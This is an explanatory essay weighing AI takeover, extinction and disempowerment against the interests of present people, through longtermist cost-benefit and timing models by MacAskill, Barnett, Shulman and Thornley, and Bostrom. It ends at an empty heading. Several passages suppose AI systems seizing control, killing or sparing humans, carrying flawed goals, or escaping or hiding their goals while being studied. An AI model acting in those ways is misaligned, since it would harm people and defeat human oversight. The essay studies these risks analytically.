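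The definition can also exclude a future in which AI systems kill all eight billion people. It refers to Earth-originating intelligent life, which includes AI systems that humans build. If those systems killed everyone and then created a flourishing civilisation of their own, the potential of Earth-originating intelligence might be largely intact. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that human extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe, so the term can also apply to a future that harms nobody now alive.

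The meaning of "extinction" caused confusion in an online debate among effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can. The organisers asked whether it was better to reduce the chance of "our" extinction or to improve the futures in which "we" survive, and a footnote defined "we" as Earth-originating intelligent life. In the *Discussion Thread*, one participant ignored the footnote because it changed the ordinary meaning of the question so much. Another followed it and said that work on AI risk is almost entirely about futures where "we" survive, "even if all the humans die". The organisers then considered a clarification that would count the end of humanity as extinction only if the AI systems left behind had no moral value. A critic objected that people who disagree about ethics would then also disagree about whether extinction had happened.

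It is also unclear how much of its potential humanity must lose for the loss to count as an existential catastrophe. Suppose AI systems took the billions of galaxies within reach and left us the solar system. On the total view, we would lose nearly all our potential. But many people think a future can be about as good as it gets without filling the universe. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are happy, free and at peace, with a thriving natural world. They say that, by ordinary intuitions, no better future would be worth a 99.9% risk of painless extinction to reach. If AI systems reliably gave us such a utopia, a person with these intuitions might not see losing the other galaxies as much of a catastrophe.

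### One number for different events

People often compare their p(doom), or estimated probability of an AI catastrophe. In *Taboo P(doom)*, Nathan Barnard objects that two people can agree on this number while having different outcomes in mind. Suppose both say 20%, but one thinks AI might kill everyone, while the other thinks it might take control of the universe and look after people very well. The first estimate implies about 1.6 billion expected deaths, and the second implies none.

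People who agree about what AI is likely to do can also give different numbers for p(doom). Someone who expects an AI takeover with 20% probability and accepts Greenblatt's figures thinks extinction is 5% likely, so they could honestly answer "20%" or "5%". If two such people gave different answers, each might think the other badly wrong about how AI works. A reader of Barnard's post pointed out that p(doom) can also mean either the chance that a catastrophe will happen or the chance that it is already unavoidable.

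The term "existential risk" misleads people in a similar way. MacAskill corrected a writer who had described 20 percentage points of existential risk as an 80% chance of survival. Existential risk includes outcomes in which humanity survives but loses its potential, so the chance of survival might be much higher than 80%.

Barnard's case for separate labels is partly moral. If failing to create future people is nothing like killing, then preventing a lasting tyranny could matter much more than maximizing the number of happy people in the universe. He also thinks that killing and slow disempowerment probably need different remedies and shouldn't be assumed equally likely. *Levels of Doom* recommends distinguishing extinction, disempowerment and "eutopia", a good future in which people can become as capable as the most advanced AI. One reader of that post recalled online polls on whether various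 futures were "doom", including one where everyone alive lives happily and dies of old age but no more babies are born. The use of a poll to decide whether that future counted suggests that people didn't have a clear idea of what "doom" meant.

The case for a single label is that extinction and disempowerment have many of the same causes. *Levels of Doom* notes that Yudkowsky presents his arguments in terms of extinction, but many of them would still apply if AI systems cared just enough to keep some people alive. Showing that AI would have no reason to kill everyone therefore doesn't show that humans would stay in control. Longtermists also need a name for the loss that both outcomes would cause.

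A broad label is most useful if possible futures fall into two groups, one very good and the other nearly worthless. Bostrom proposed "Maxipok", a rule of thumb for people trying to do good impartially, which tells them to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi argue that there are too many possible futures in between. They split the expected value that an action adds into two parts:

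(Pₓ − P_b)·K_b + Pₓ·(Kₓ − K_b)

Pₓ is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if we take the action, and Kₓ is the average value of the future if we avoid it. P_b and K_b are the same quantities without the action. The first part is the value of making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the value of making the future better if we avoid catastrophe.

They imagine that a world government could cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would permanently make the future 5% worse by entrenching authoritarian control. If a future without the government is worth 1 and no other catastrophe threatens, removing the extinction risk adds 0.01 to the future's expected value and authoritarian control subtracts 0.05. Maxipok recommends the government even though it reduces the expected value of the future.

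The calculation could give the opposite result for people alive now. A 1% risk of extinction means about 82 million expected deaths, and many people would give up some freedom to prevent that. In this example, a rule meant to protect the distant future would serve the present generation better than the future.

Some readers of *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the argument, defend the rule. One says that a rule of thumb can't be false, and that critics need to show that another rule would give better answers in practice. Another thinks the rule is easier to cooperate on, since the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world while disagreeing about which values should shape it. This is a good reason for a shared goal, but it supports preventing extinction better than preventing every permanent loss of humanity's potential, because the three governments would have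 to agree on what that potential was before they could agree that it had been lost.

### Who should guide the future?

Longtermists now talk less about extinction than they used to. Hutchinson says in a May 2026 post that a decade ago, people who worried about the next trillion years were very often trying to prevent events that would kill everyone. Now they are much more likely to work on dangers such as a few people using AI to gain extreme power.

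She describes several changes that might justify this. AI models understand what people want better than many researchers expected, which makes alignment look more promising. Progress has been fast, but slow enough for ambitious people to realize they could use advanced AI to gain power, and to plan for this before governments can respond. She also thinks the US government has become less respectful of the separation of powers and unusually hostile to AI safety laws.

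But she suspects that some of the shift happened for weaker reasons. Talking about concentration of power helps to build a broad coalition, because it worries many people who find extinction far-fetched. She also doubts that there are many ways to predictably change the distant future besides preventing extinction. The effects of most other attempts fade within years or centuries, whereas extinction looks permanent.

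MacAskill replies that AI safety is mainly about "who we want to guide the future" rather than whether civilisation survives, because AI systems would carry civilisation on even if humans lost control. He thinks there is a less than 1% chance that something will happen by 2100 to prevent Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars. Even if a pandemic killed every human, he thinks another species capable of technology would probably evolve. But he thinks there is a more than 50% chance that something that happens by 2100 will meaningfully affect the long-term value of civilisation, although he gives a lower figure for effects that we could predict.

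*Better Futures*, published by Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works, gives an example of how this changes a longtermist's priorities. Suppose there is a 20% chance that we don't survive, and that a future in which we do survive would be only 10% as good as it could be. Eliminating the risk to survival would add 2% of the value of the best feasible future, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72%. But if the 20% were the chance of extinction within their lifetimes, people alive today would still face that chance of being killed.

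When commenters pressed him, MacAskill said that if AI disempowers humanity, there is perhaps an 80% chance or more that humans survive beyond 2100. His main reason is the same as Greenblatt's: our civilisation uses about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so a few AI systems with even a slight reason to keep humans alive could easily do so. Another commenter thinks there are compelling arguments that extinction is the most likely result. The objections to Greenblatt's appeal to a weak motive apply equally to MacAskill's figure.

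The survival of the species is also a very low standard for present people, since a reserve of 10,000 humans would meet it even if AI systems had killed nearly everyone else. Greenblatt estimates that the species has a 75% chance of surviving a takeover, close to MacAskill's figure, but that half of all living people would die.

MacAskill is more optimistic. He thinks that in most cases of disempowerment, people in general would feel "pretty fine with it". If he is right, present people have much less reason to fear losing control, and the case for preventing it depends more on the long-term future. Someone who cares only about the present generation might reasonably accept comfortable disempowerment in exchange for better medicine and greater wealth. This makes it harder to present AI safety as one cause that serves present and future people equally.

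MacAskill's figures are his own judgement, and there is little evidence of what longtermists as a whole believe. He reports a survey from a February 2026 meeting on existential security, where participants ranked AI-enabled concentration of power first among nine priorities, misaligned AI second and biological risks fifth. Only 16 people answered, and he warns that they may not have been typical. He also estimates that these communities still put ten to a hundred times as much money and labour into AI safety as into concentration of power.

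### Could an AI civilisation make up for the loss?

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics of AI, accepts that AI systems might replace humanity but questions whether this would destroy most of the future's value. Many effective altruists argue that advanced AI should be delayed because a catastrophe would be vastly worse than a few years of slower progress. Barnett thinks this reasoning applies to an asteroid, which could leave nobody to build a civilisation, but not automatically to AI, because AI systems might go on to fill the universe with worthwhile lives after humans were gone.

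He argues that, on a strictly impartial view, it shouldn't matter whether the beings who enjoy those lives are human. Every generation dies and is replaced by new people, and he sees replacement by AI as similar in some ways. He still considers human extinction unacceptable and calls it a devastating tragedy for the people who died, but he denies that it would also be an astronomically large loss. He suspects that people who disagree are often attached to the human species itself rather than to welfare in general.

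Barnett supports this with a choice between two futures. In one, everyone alive gets another hundred years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone suffers through two brutal years and dies in pain, but a new set of humans takes their place. He expects most people to choose the first, even though humanity goes extinct in it. He did not test this with a survey, but he is probably right. However, he has made the two futures as different as he can for present people, so someone could choose the hundred good years and still think the end of humanity a very great loss.

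Some of Barnett's critics doubt that AI systems will be conscious, and a universe full of machines that feel nothing would have no welfare in it. Barnett grants that this would be a good reason for concern, but says that effective altruists seldom argue for it and more often argue that AI systems probably will be conscious. A reader of *Taboo P(doom)* similarly separates two kinds of doom in which everyone dies. In the first, mindless machines replace us or nothing does. In the second, which the reader thinks is "maybe not so bad", our successors are conscious and spread a rich culture through space.

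Other critics expect AI systems to care about the wrong things. Human values tend to last from one generation to the next because parents and children share genes and a culture, but an AI system might keep very few of those values. Barnett replies that AI systems will learn from human writing and from training that people design. He thinks nobody has good evidence about whether an AI civilisation would be better or worse than ours by impartial standards, so we should suspend judgement. One critic accepts that he values human civilisation more. Another argues that we have obligations to the next generations of humans and no right to trade away their influence over the future.

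If Barnett is right, the three imagined futures rank differently. Suppose an AI civilisation would be exactly as valuable as the human one it replaced. The comfortable case would then be as good as survival even on the total view, provided people alive now did equally well in both. The violent case would be worse than either because it would cut lives short. A person-affecting view gives the same ranking, so someone who counts all future lives and someone who counts only present ones could agree that the main thing at stake is what happens to people alive now.

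However, the two civilisations would have to be almost exactly equal in value. If an AI future were worth 99% as much as a human one, the missing 1% would still be 7.5 × 10¹⁵ life-years on Bostrom's low figure for the number of future lives. That is about 23,000 times the value of the forty good years for everyone now alive. Those years would make up at least a tenth of the difference between the violent case and survival only if the AI future fell short by no more than about four parts in a million. And if the AI future were slightly better than ours, on the total view it would be better to let AI replace us, whatever happened to the eight billion people now alive.

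Suspending judgement might avoid this problem if it means treating the two futures as equally good in expectation. But if someone who holds the total view then leaned even very slightly towards a human future or an AI one, the long run would again outweigh present people. Barnett considers impartial totals but also gives extra weight to his family, his friends and other people now alive, which would explain why their deaths matter so much to him even if the AI future turned out to be better.

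The comfortable and violent cases might also differ in what kind of AI succeeds us. AI systems that gave people good lives because they cared about them would probably have values closer to ours than systems that boiled the oceans, so they might do more good with the rest of the universe. A longtermist would then have a large reason to prefer the comfortable case, in addition to its small chance of escape. The reason would be weaker if the systems had spared people only in exchange for something from someone else, as Greenblatt expects would often be the case when people are spared.

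## Does the same work protect people alive now and the long future?

Someone with no view about the far future can still want to prevent a disaster that might kill them. Scott Alexander made this argument in his 2022 post, *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"*. He cited researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If that was right, he wrote, unaligned AI might kill anyone under about fifty, along with everyone they knew. He thought it inefficient to begin the case for AI safety by asking people how much they cared about the year 30,000. He took the same view of pandemics and nuclear war, because the typical longtermist-funded project aimed to prevent a disaster in the next 10 to 30 years.

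This is a good reason to do something about AI, but there are many other good things to do, such as buying malaria nets or building hospitals. Alexander had shown that the danger matters to everyone, but other effective altruists replied that preventing extinction ranks clearly above these other causes only for people who also care about future generations.

MacAskill agreed that a sane world would do far more about global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next twenty years. But he was wary of winning people over with a reason that might stop applying. People who are told to eat less meat for their health may switch from beef to chicken, which means killing many more animals. Similarly, people who work on AI safety because they fear dying soon might leave if AI progress slowed. They might also overlook a future in which AI does what its owners want and they use it to make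 bad values permanent. MacAskill thinks this accounts for a large part of the value the future could lose.

### What does it cost to save a life?

Suppose $10 billion would lower the risk of everyone dying by one percentage point, say from 10% to 9%. With about eight billion people alive, that would save 80 million lives in expectation, at $125 each.

The usual comparison is with the charities recommended by GiveWell, an organisation that looks for the cheapest reliable ways to save and improve lives. GiveWell (2021, updated November 2025) estimates that saving a life costs an average of $3,500 with vitamin A supplements and $5,500 with malaria nets. At $125 a life, preventing extinction would be 28 to 44 times cheaper, without counting anyone not yet born.

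But the $10 billion is an assumption. Nobody has measured what it costs to lower the risk of extinction by a percentage point, and if the guess is wrong by a factor of a hundred, the cost per life is wrong by the same factor. The table shows the cost per life for different amounts of spending and reductions in risk.

| Money spent | 1 point less risk | 0.1 point | 0.01 point | 0.001 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
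| $1 billion | $12.50 | $125 | $1,250 | $12,500 |
| $10 billion | $125 | $1,250 | $12,500 | $125,000 |
| $100 billion | $1,250 | $12,500 | $125,000 | $1.25 million |
| $1 trillion | $12,500 | $125,000 | $1.25 million | $12.5 million |

GiveWell's charities are cheaper wherever the table shows $12,500 or more. Preventing extinction loses its advantage once it costs $280–440 billion to reduce the risk by one percentage point. With a budget of $10 billion, it loses its advantage once the reduction in risk falls to about one chance in 2,800 to one in 4,400.

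These sums also make preventing extinction look too cheap, for two reasons. First, they are based on an AI catastrophe killing everyone, but Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of us, which would double the cost per life saved. Second, they count all deaths equally, but the nets mostly save small children, who might live another 65 years, while the average person alive today has about 40 years left. Adjusting for both raises $125 to about $400, which is still far less than GiveWell's charities cost. But $1,250 becomes about $4,100, which is roughly the same as theirs.

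Alexander estimated that a one in a million chance of preventing the apocalypse was worth 7,000 lives, which GiveWell's charities could save for $30 million. He thought that spending $30 million on existential risk could probably give a much better chance than that, so the two causes would rarely be close in how much good they do per dollar.

Greaves and MacAskill more cautiously estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety would reduce existential risk by at least one in 100,000. At that rate, $30 million would buy only about a one in three million chance of averting a catastrophe. Even if every existential catastrophe killed everyone, $1 billion would save 80,000 people now alive, at $12,500 each, more than twice what it costs to save them with malaria nets. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of a hundred trillion future lives, it would also save a billion future people, at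 a dollar each. So a longtermist could think this an outstanding use of money, while someone who counted only present people would do better to buy nets.

Each further reduction in risk would also cost more. If the first percentage point cost $10 billion and the second cost $100 billion, the second would still be a good buy at $1,250 a life. A third at $1 trillion would not be, although a longtermist would want to pay for it.

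The same is true of malaria nets. GiveWell illustrates this with a charity that spends its first $1 million where malaria is worst, at $5,000 per life saved, and its next $2 million where there is less malaria, at $8,000. The amount that could usefully be spent on nets is also limited. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, according to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, so even if every death could be prevented for $5,500, the total cost would be $3.3 billion a year. The comparison is therefore more useful for deciding where to give the next few million dollars than for deciding what to do with $300 billion.

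The evidence for malaria nets is also much stronger than the evidence for AI safety work. Many high-quality studies support nets, though GiveWell still warns that its estimates are often highly uncertain. The estimates for AI safety are guesses about an event that has never happened. Someone who counts only present people therefore has good reason to be cautious when the two prices are within a factor of ten of each other, while a longtermist can be wrong by a factor of a thousand and reach the same decision.

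### How much should a government pay?

Governments in rich countries routinely pay far more than $5,500 to save a life. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at $11.8 million when it decides whether a safety measure is worth its cost. Economists estimate such figures from how much people will pay to reduce small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death.

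Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* applies this method to disasters that would kill at least five billion people. It combines Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the risk is spread evenly over the century, an American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

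They then propose a ten-year programme of vaccines, protective equipment, monitoring for new diseases, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research, and argue for it in five steps.

1. The programme would cost less than $400 billion.
2. It would lower the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. That would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
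5. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and is discounted at 7% a year, it is still worth $646 billion.

About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans alive today. Their share alone is worth $517 billion, so the programme passes a cost-benefit test even if future generations are given no weight. Under assumptions Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

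The weak point is the estimate of how much the programme would reduce risk. To support their figure of 0.1 percentage points, Shulman and Thornley ask us to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This explains what the figure means, but it isn't evidence that the figure is right. They call their estimates for AI the most speculative.

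AI safety is also a small part of the programme, with an expected cost of up to $10 billion. Most of the remaining money would go on defences against disease. On the paper's most cautious assumptions, $10 billion of AI safety work would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000. It would have to lower the risk by much more to do as much good per dollar as malaria nets.

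The whole programme would fail GiveWell's test. Reducing the risk by 0.1 points would save five million lives worldwide, at $80,000 each. Even a reduction of 0.5 points would cost $16,000 per life, about three times as much as malaria nets. So two people who care only about the present generation could disagree about the programme because one advises the US government and the other advises a donor who can help anyone in the world.

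Shulman and Thornley don't think governments should go as far as strong longtermists might want. If losing the long future would be an overwhelming moral loss, almost any sacrifice would be worth making for a tiny reduction in risk. A government might build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, or pay scientists to abandon their research, and cut pensions and medical care to fund these policies. Voters would soon remove such a government, and Shulman and Thornley also think it would be wrong to impose these policies on people who don't want them.

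They identify three places where their approach stops short of a strong longtermist policy:

- It would not pay for safety measures whose cost is greater than their value to citizens.
- It would put more of its money into preventing nuclear war, which is much more likely to kill billions of people than to end humanity's future.
- It would spend little on refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild, because these would save very few people now alive.

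Shulman and Thornley would narrow the last gap by counting citizens' moral concerns. Governments sometimes count what people are willing to pay for things that don't benefit them personally, such as wheelchair access for others. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Longtermists could try to persuade people to pay more, but Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should not press the government to spend more than citizens would support.

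They argue that a government following these rules would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one, because the best measures would already have funding and each new measure would have less risk left to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease infects more than a thousand people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak ends humanity's future. The total risk is 1%. Halving either chance cuts the total by half a percentage point, but halving the other afterwards cuts it by only a quarter of a point.

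Even so, "almost as much" may not satisfy a strong longtermist. If the extra spending lowered the risk of extinction by only one in 10,000, it would save a trillion future lives in expectation on Bostrom's low estimate. Shulman and Thornley's better answer is that voters would not accept a strong longtermist policy, so it isn't a realistic option.

### What happens if the work succeeds?

Two projects can cost the same and be equally likely to succeed but help different people. Comparing what each would do for the three imagined futures can show this.

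Suppose an AI developer can't give a system the right goals but can train it never to kill people. Without this training, the system would take over and kill everyone. With it, the system still takes over but leaves people to live comfortably while the population dwindles because few have children.

For people alive now, this would be an extraordinary achievement. If the training had a 1% chance of making this difference, it would be worth about 3.3 billion years of good life, as much as 44 million lives of 75 years. On the total view, using Bostrom's low figure, it would be worth no more than raising humanity's chance of survival by one in 230 million. (This leaves out any chance that people escape during the comfortable decades, which could be worth much more.)

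Suppose that an AI system already serves people well, but a flaw in its goals will lead it to let the air become unbreathable in 150 years. If researchers found the flaw in time to correct it, humanity would survive. On the total view, even a one in a million chance of achieving this would outweigh forty good years for everyone now alive. On a person-affecting view that counts only existing people, correcting the flaw would be worth almost nothing, because they would all be dead before the air became unbreathable.

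There are two exceptions. If medicine let people live for many centuries, some of those alive today would eventually need the air. And if Scheffler is right that our lives go better when we expect humanity to continue, correcting the flaw would help people who knew about it.

Real policies are seldom so one-sided, but Shulman and Thornley discuss some that come close. They repeat a recommendation that governments keep AI systems out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war over the next century at about 5%, and the chance that nuclear war destroys humanity's long-term potential at 0.1%. Preventing such a war would save billions of people now alive, but reducing the risk of war would directly reduce existential risk by about a fiftieth as much. The indirect effect could be larger, because a war could leave the survivors less able to deal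 with other dangers. Refuges would do more for the long future than for people alive now, since most people would still die but humanity might recover.

Much of AI safety research would help both people alive now and future generations if it worked. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a system, which might reveal a dangerous goal before the system's release. Testing rules could stop a company from releasing a system it can't control. If any of these prevented an AI takeover that would have killed everyone within a few years, people alive now would live out their lives and humanity would keep its future. People alive now would gain less if, as MacAskill expects, a takeover would usually leave them comfortable.

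Whether AI safety work protects both people alive now and the long future depends on how long its solutions last. A method might control AI systems for forty years, then fail when they became too capable for people to supervise. For most people alive today, this would be nearly as good as a permanent solution, but it would leave the long future unprotected. A longtermist therefore has more reason to ask whether a safety method will work on much more capable systems, and may prefer slower research on that question to a quick fix. The quick fix would still have long-term value if it gave researchers time to find a better one.

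Work on the harms that AI already causes could protect the future too. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that these harms can make other existential risks worse. For example, convincing fake videos might make it harder for two governments to calm a nuclear crisis. This argument undermines the assumption that people must choose between solving today's problems and protecting the long future. But the paper doesn't estimate how likely the scenarios it proposes are, so we can't use it to decide whether a longtermist should fund work against fake videos rather than work on alignment.

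### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics think people have to choose between reducing present harms and preventing extinction, because attention is limited. AI systems can already discriminate against people, produce fake pornography and spread false information. If politicians and journalists spend their time on extinction, they may neglect these problems. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and a *Washington Post* article that called the danger "a purely hypothetical risk". Some critics add that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, because it makes their products sound powerful and draws attention away from the damage those products do now.

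Anyone who expects AI to kill people within decades is also worried about the present generation, although the dispute is usually presented as one between the present and the long term. The critics' case therefore depends largely on whether the danger is real. If it is, it may deserve some of the attention that would otherwise go to smaller harms, whereas any attention to an imaginary danger is wasted.

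*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and questions each one. One step holds that talk of existential risk has increased excitement about AI and investment in it. The paper suggests that the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that the investment then made more people worry about existential risk. Even if the talk did bring in money, that wouldn't mean anyone was neglecting present harms. Companies have reason to care about those harms anyway, because a biased or offensive product damages their brand.

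The mathematician Olle Häggström describes the quarrel as one between "AI ethics", which mostly studies the harms of present systems, and "AI safety", which mostly studies the danger of losing control of future ones. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) says he expected each side to accuse the other of stealing attention, but found that the calls to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. Safety researchers rarely objected to work on bias or privacy, but were annoyed by the demand that they stop talking about extinction. Häggström says he belongs mostly to the safety side, so his impression of who is being unreasonable deserves some caution.

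He questions the assumption that the two fields compete for a fixed amount of attention. Worry about extinction might make people more interested in the dangers of AI generally, and some of that interest could benefit research on present harms. He cites two early studies that point this way. Grunewald (2023) found that, on several measures, AI ethics seemed to have gained a good deal of attention and funding by the end of 2023, after warnings about extinction became prominent that spring. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also just made AI famous, which could explain the increase. In an experiment by Friedrich (2023), people became more supportive of tackling ethical problems after reading about AI safety concerns.

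Häggström also speculates about why some AI ethicists dismiss existential risk. He suggests, for instance, that people who see most problems as conflicts between privileged and marginalised groups may struggle with a danger that threatens everyone equally. He admits this is the most speculative part of his essay. It does little to settle the argument, since one could just as easily speculate that AI safety researchers like to believe they are saving the world.

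His advice to his own side is more useful. He still accepts the longtermist argument for AI safety but has become less keen to use it in public. He thinks talking about people thousands of years from now is a roundabout way to say that AI might kill us and our families within years, and it may give the impression that there is no hurry.

He also thinks the two sides should work together against those who want companies to develop AI as fast as possible. He quotes a remark Alexander made in December 2022, soon after users found ways to make ChatGPT produce racist slurs and instructions for making drugs. Alexander said that people who wanted less racist AI and people who didn't want AI to kill them had the same problem, because the leading companies didn't know how to control their systems. Some technical work does address both concerns, but a better method of control wouldn't by itself stop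 a company from using AI to watch its workers or replace them.

The largest direct test of the distraction claim is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The two Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 of them British. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to a control group that read no headlines. They had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep them consistent.

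Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about existential risk should have become less worried about those harms.

Reading about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment it slightly increased the belief that AI could cause them. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

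One result did fit the distraction claim. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the many tests (p = 0.051). The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, found a small difference in the opposite direction, which could easily have been due to chance. The evidence on this measure is mixed, and the paper's title is stronger than the evidence supports.

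People could also rate themselves very worried about both kinds of danger. Critics are concerned about what happens when there isn't enough attention or time for both. A newspaper has one front page, and a parliamentary committee may have time for only one bill on AI. Someone can still consider biased hiring software a serious problem while the committee spends the whole year on superintelligence.

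*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews how people come to treat AI systems as if they were human. It accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against a simple version of the distraction claim, but notes that they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts these results with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible. To test that claim, researchers would need to follow budgets and legislation over several years, since a few headlines can't show how an institution changes its priorities.

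## When do present people and the long future call for different AI timing?

Money spent on AI safety can often help both people alive now and future generations, but it is harder to find a timetable for AI that suits both. If AI companies slow down, researchers get longer to make powerful systems safe, which protects everyone who might ever live. But if those systems would also cure cancer and ageing, some people alive today will die before the cures arrive.

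Bostrom has written about both sides of this choice. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued mainly from the interests of everyone who might ever live. On this view, every year of delay before humanity settles space wastes an enormous number of possible lives. Extinction would be far worse, though, because a civilisation that starts late still gets nearly all of its future. If the future could last a billion years, adding one percentage point of extinction risk would lose as much expected value as a delay of ten million years.

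Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, deliberately counts only people who already exist, and its advice is very different from that of his 2003 paper. Suppose that waiting a century would lower the chance that superintelligence kills everyone from 10% to 9%. The 2003 argument clearly favours waiting. But waiting would be a disaster for people alive now, because almost all of them would die of something else first. Both papers can be right about this case, since they answer the question for different groups of people.

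### An operation on eight billion patients

The simplest model in the 2026 paper compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. It uses the life expectancies mentioned earlier: 40 years without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if the launch goes well, which means a yearly risk of death of about 0.07%. If the launch goes badly, everyone dies at once. When the chance of universal death is x, launching raises life expectancy if

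(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

A more general version allows for how good life is. Let m₀ be a person's yearly risk of death without superintelligence and m₁ the risk after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of life before and after. Launching now is then better for people alive today if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

If life after the launch were twice as good as life now, the limit would rise from 97% to nearly 99%. Length of life matters much more. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

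Bostrom considers 1,400 years cautious, because superintelligence might also prevent many accidents and infections. But nobody knows whether medicine can stop ageing, and he assumes that everyone alive would get the treatment. He also leaves out futures in which people survive but suffer terribly. Including them would make a launch less attractive even to someone who thinks only of their own life.

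### How long is it worth waiting?

Developers could also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom supposes that this research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage of itself each year. A year's delay then has a benefit, which is the fall in risk, and a cost, which is the death of people whom a successful launch would have saved. While the risk is high, it falls quickly. As it shrinks, each further year removes less of it, until waiting is no longer worthwhile. The best time to launch is when the risk has come down to

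(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where r is the rate at which it falls.

If the risk falls each year by 5% of its current level, this formula gives a launch threshold of 32%. Developers who start with a 50% risk should therefore wait just under nine years and then launch, with about a one in three chance of killing everyone. Developers who start with a 20% risk are already below the threshold, so they should launch at once.

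Very slow and very fast safety research both favour an early launch, while rates in between favour the longest waits. If the risk starts at 50% and research lowers it by only 1% of its current level each year, waiting achieves so little that developers should launch immediately. If research instead halves the risk every year, it falls to 3% in four years.

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in several steps. The table shows how each step affects one case, in which the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current value each year. The figures are illustrative calculations from his formulas, and each row includes the changes from the rows above.

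| Version of the model | Best delay | Risk of extinction at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 9 years | 32% |
| Later years count for less, at 3% a year | 15 years | 23% |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | 6 years | 37% |
| Extra years add less to a long life | 9 years | 31% |

Discounting makes people more willing to delay the launch, because most of what they stand to gain lies centuries away. But if life after the launch would be much better than life now, discounting can instead make people less willing to wait, because they want the better life to start soon.

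The last row accounts for the fact that most people value ten extra years more when they would otherwise have 30 than when they would otherwise have 1,390. Bostrom draws on studies in health economics and treats the value of a life as its length raised to the power 0.74. In the simple choice between now and never, this lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to 93%. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, and under the formula they would be right to refuse. However, the formula also implies that someone with 40 years left should accept if winning would give them a little over 102 years instead. Many people would refuse that too, so the formula may still understate their caution.

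These versions all assume steady progress on safety. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once developers have a finished system that they can study and test before releasing it. He imagines very fast progress for a few weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a gradual slowdown as researchers run out of easier problems. A pause once the system exists therefore improves safety more than an equally long pause earlier. In many scenarios the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach the capability quickly and then wait some months or a few years.

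In another version, developers test the system as they go, launching soon if it keeps passing and holding it back if it keeps failing. This can shorten the wait for a safe system and lengthen it for a dangerous one, but only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

The plan depends on developers being able to control a finished system while they study it. If the system could escape or hide its goals, rushing to build it would bring forward the most dangerous period. A longtermist might also favor pausing late, when researchers can learn most, but would want the pause to last much longer.

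Present people would lose less by waiting for superintelligence if medicine advanced without it. Bostrom says it might make sense to launch in 50 years' time if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years without superintelligence, since most people now alive could still expect to be alive at the launch. He models progress in AI safety in great detail but doesn't estimate how likely such a medical advance is. Readers of the paper complained about this omission. Their complaint has some merit, because the case for hurrying depends on there being no other way to save the same people.

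### Would an early launch help the worst off?

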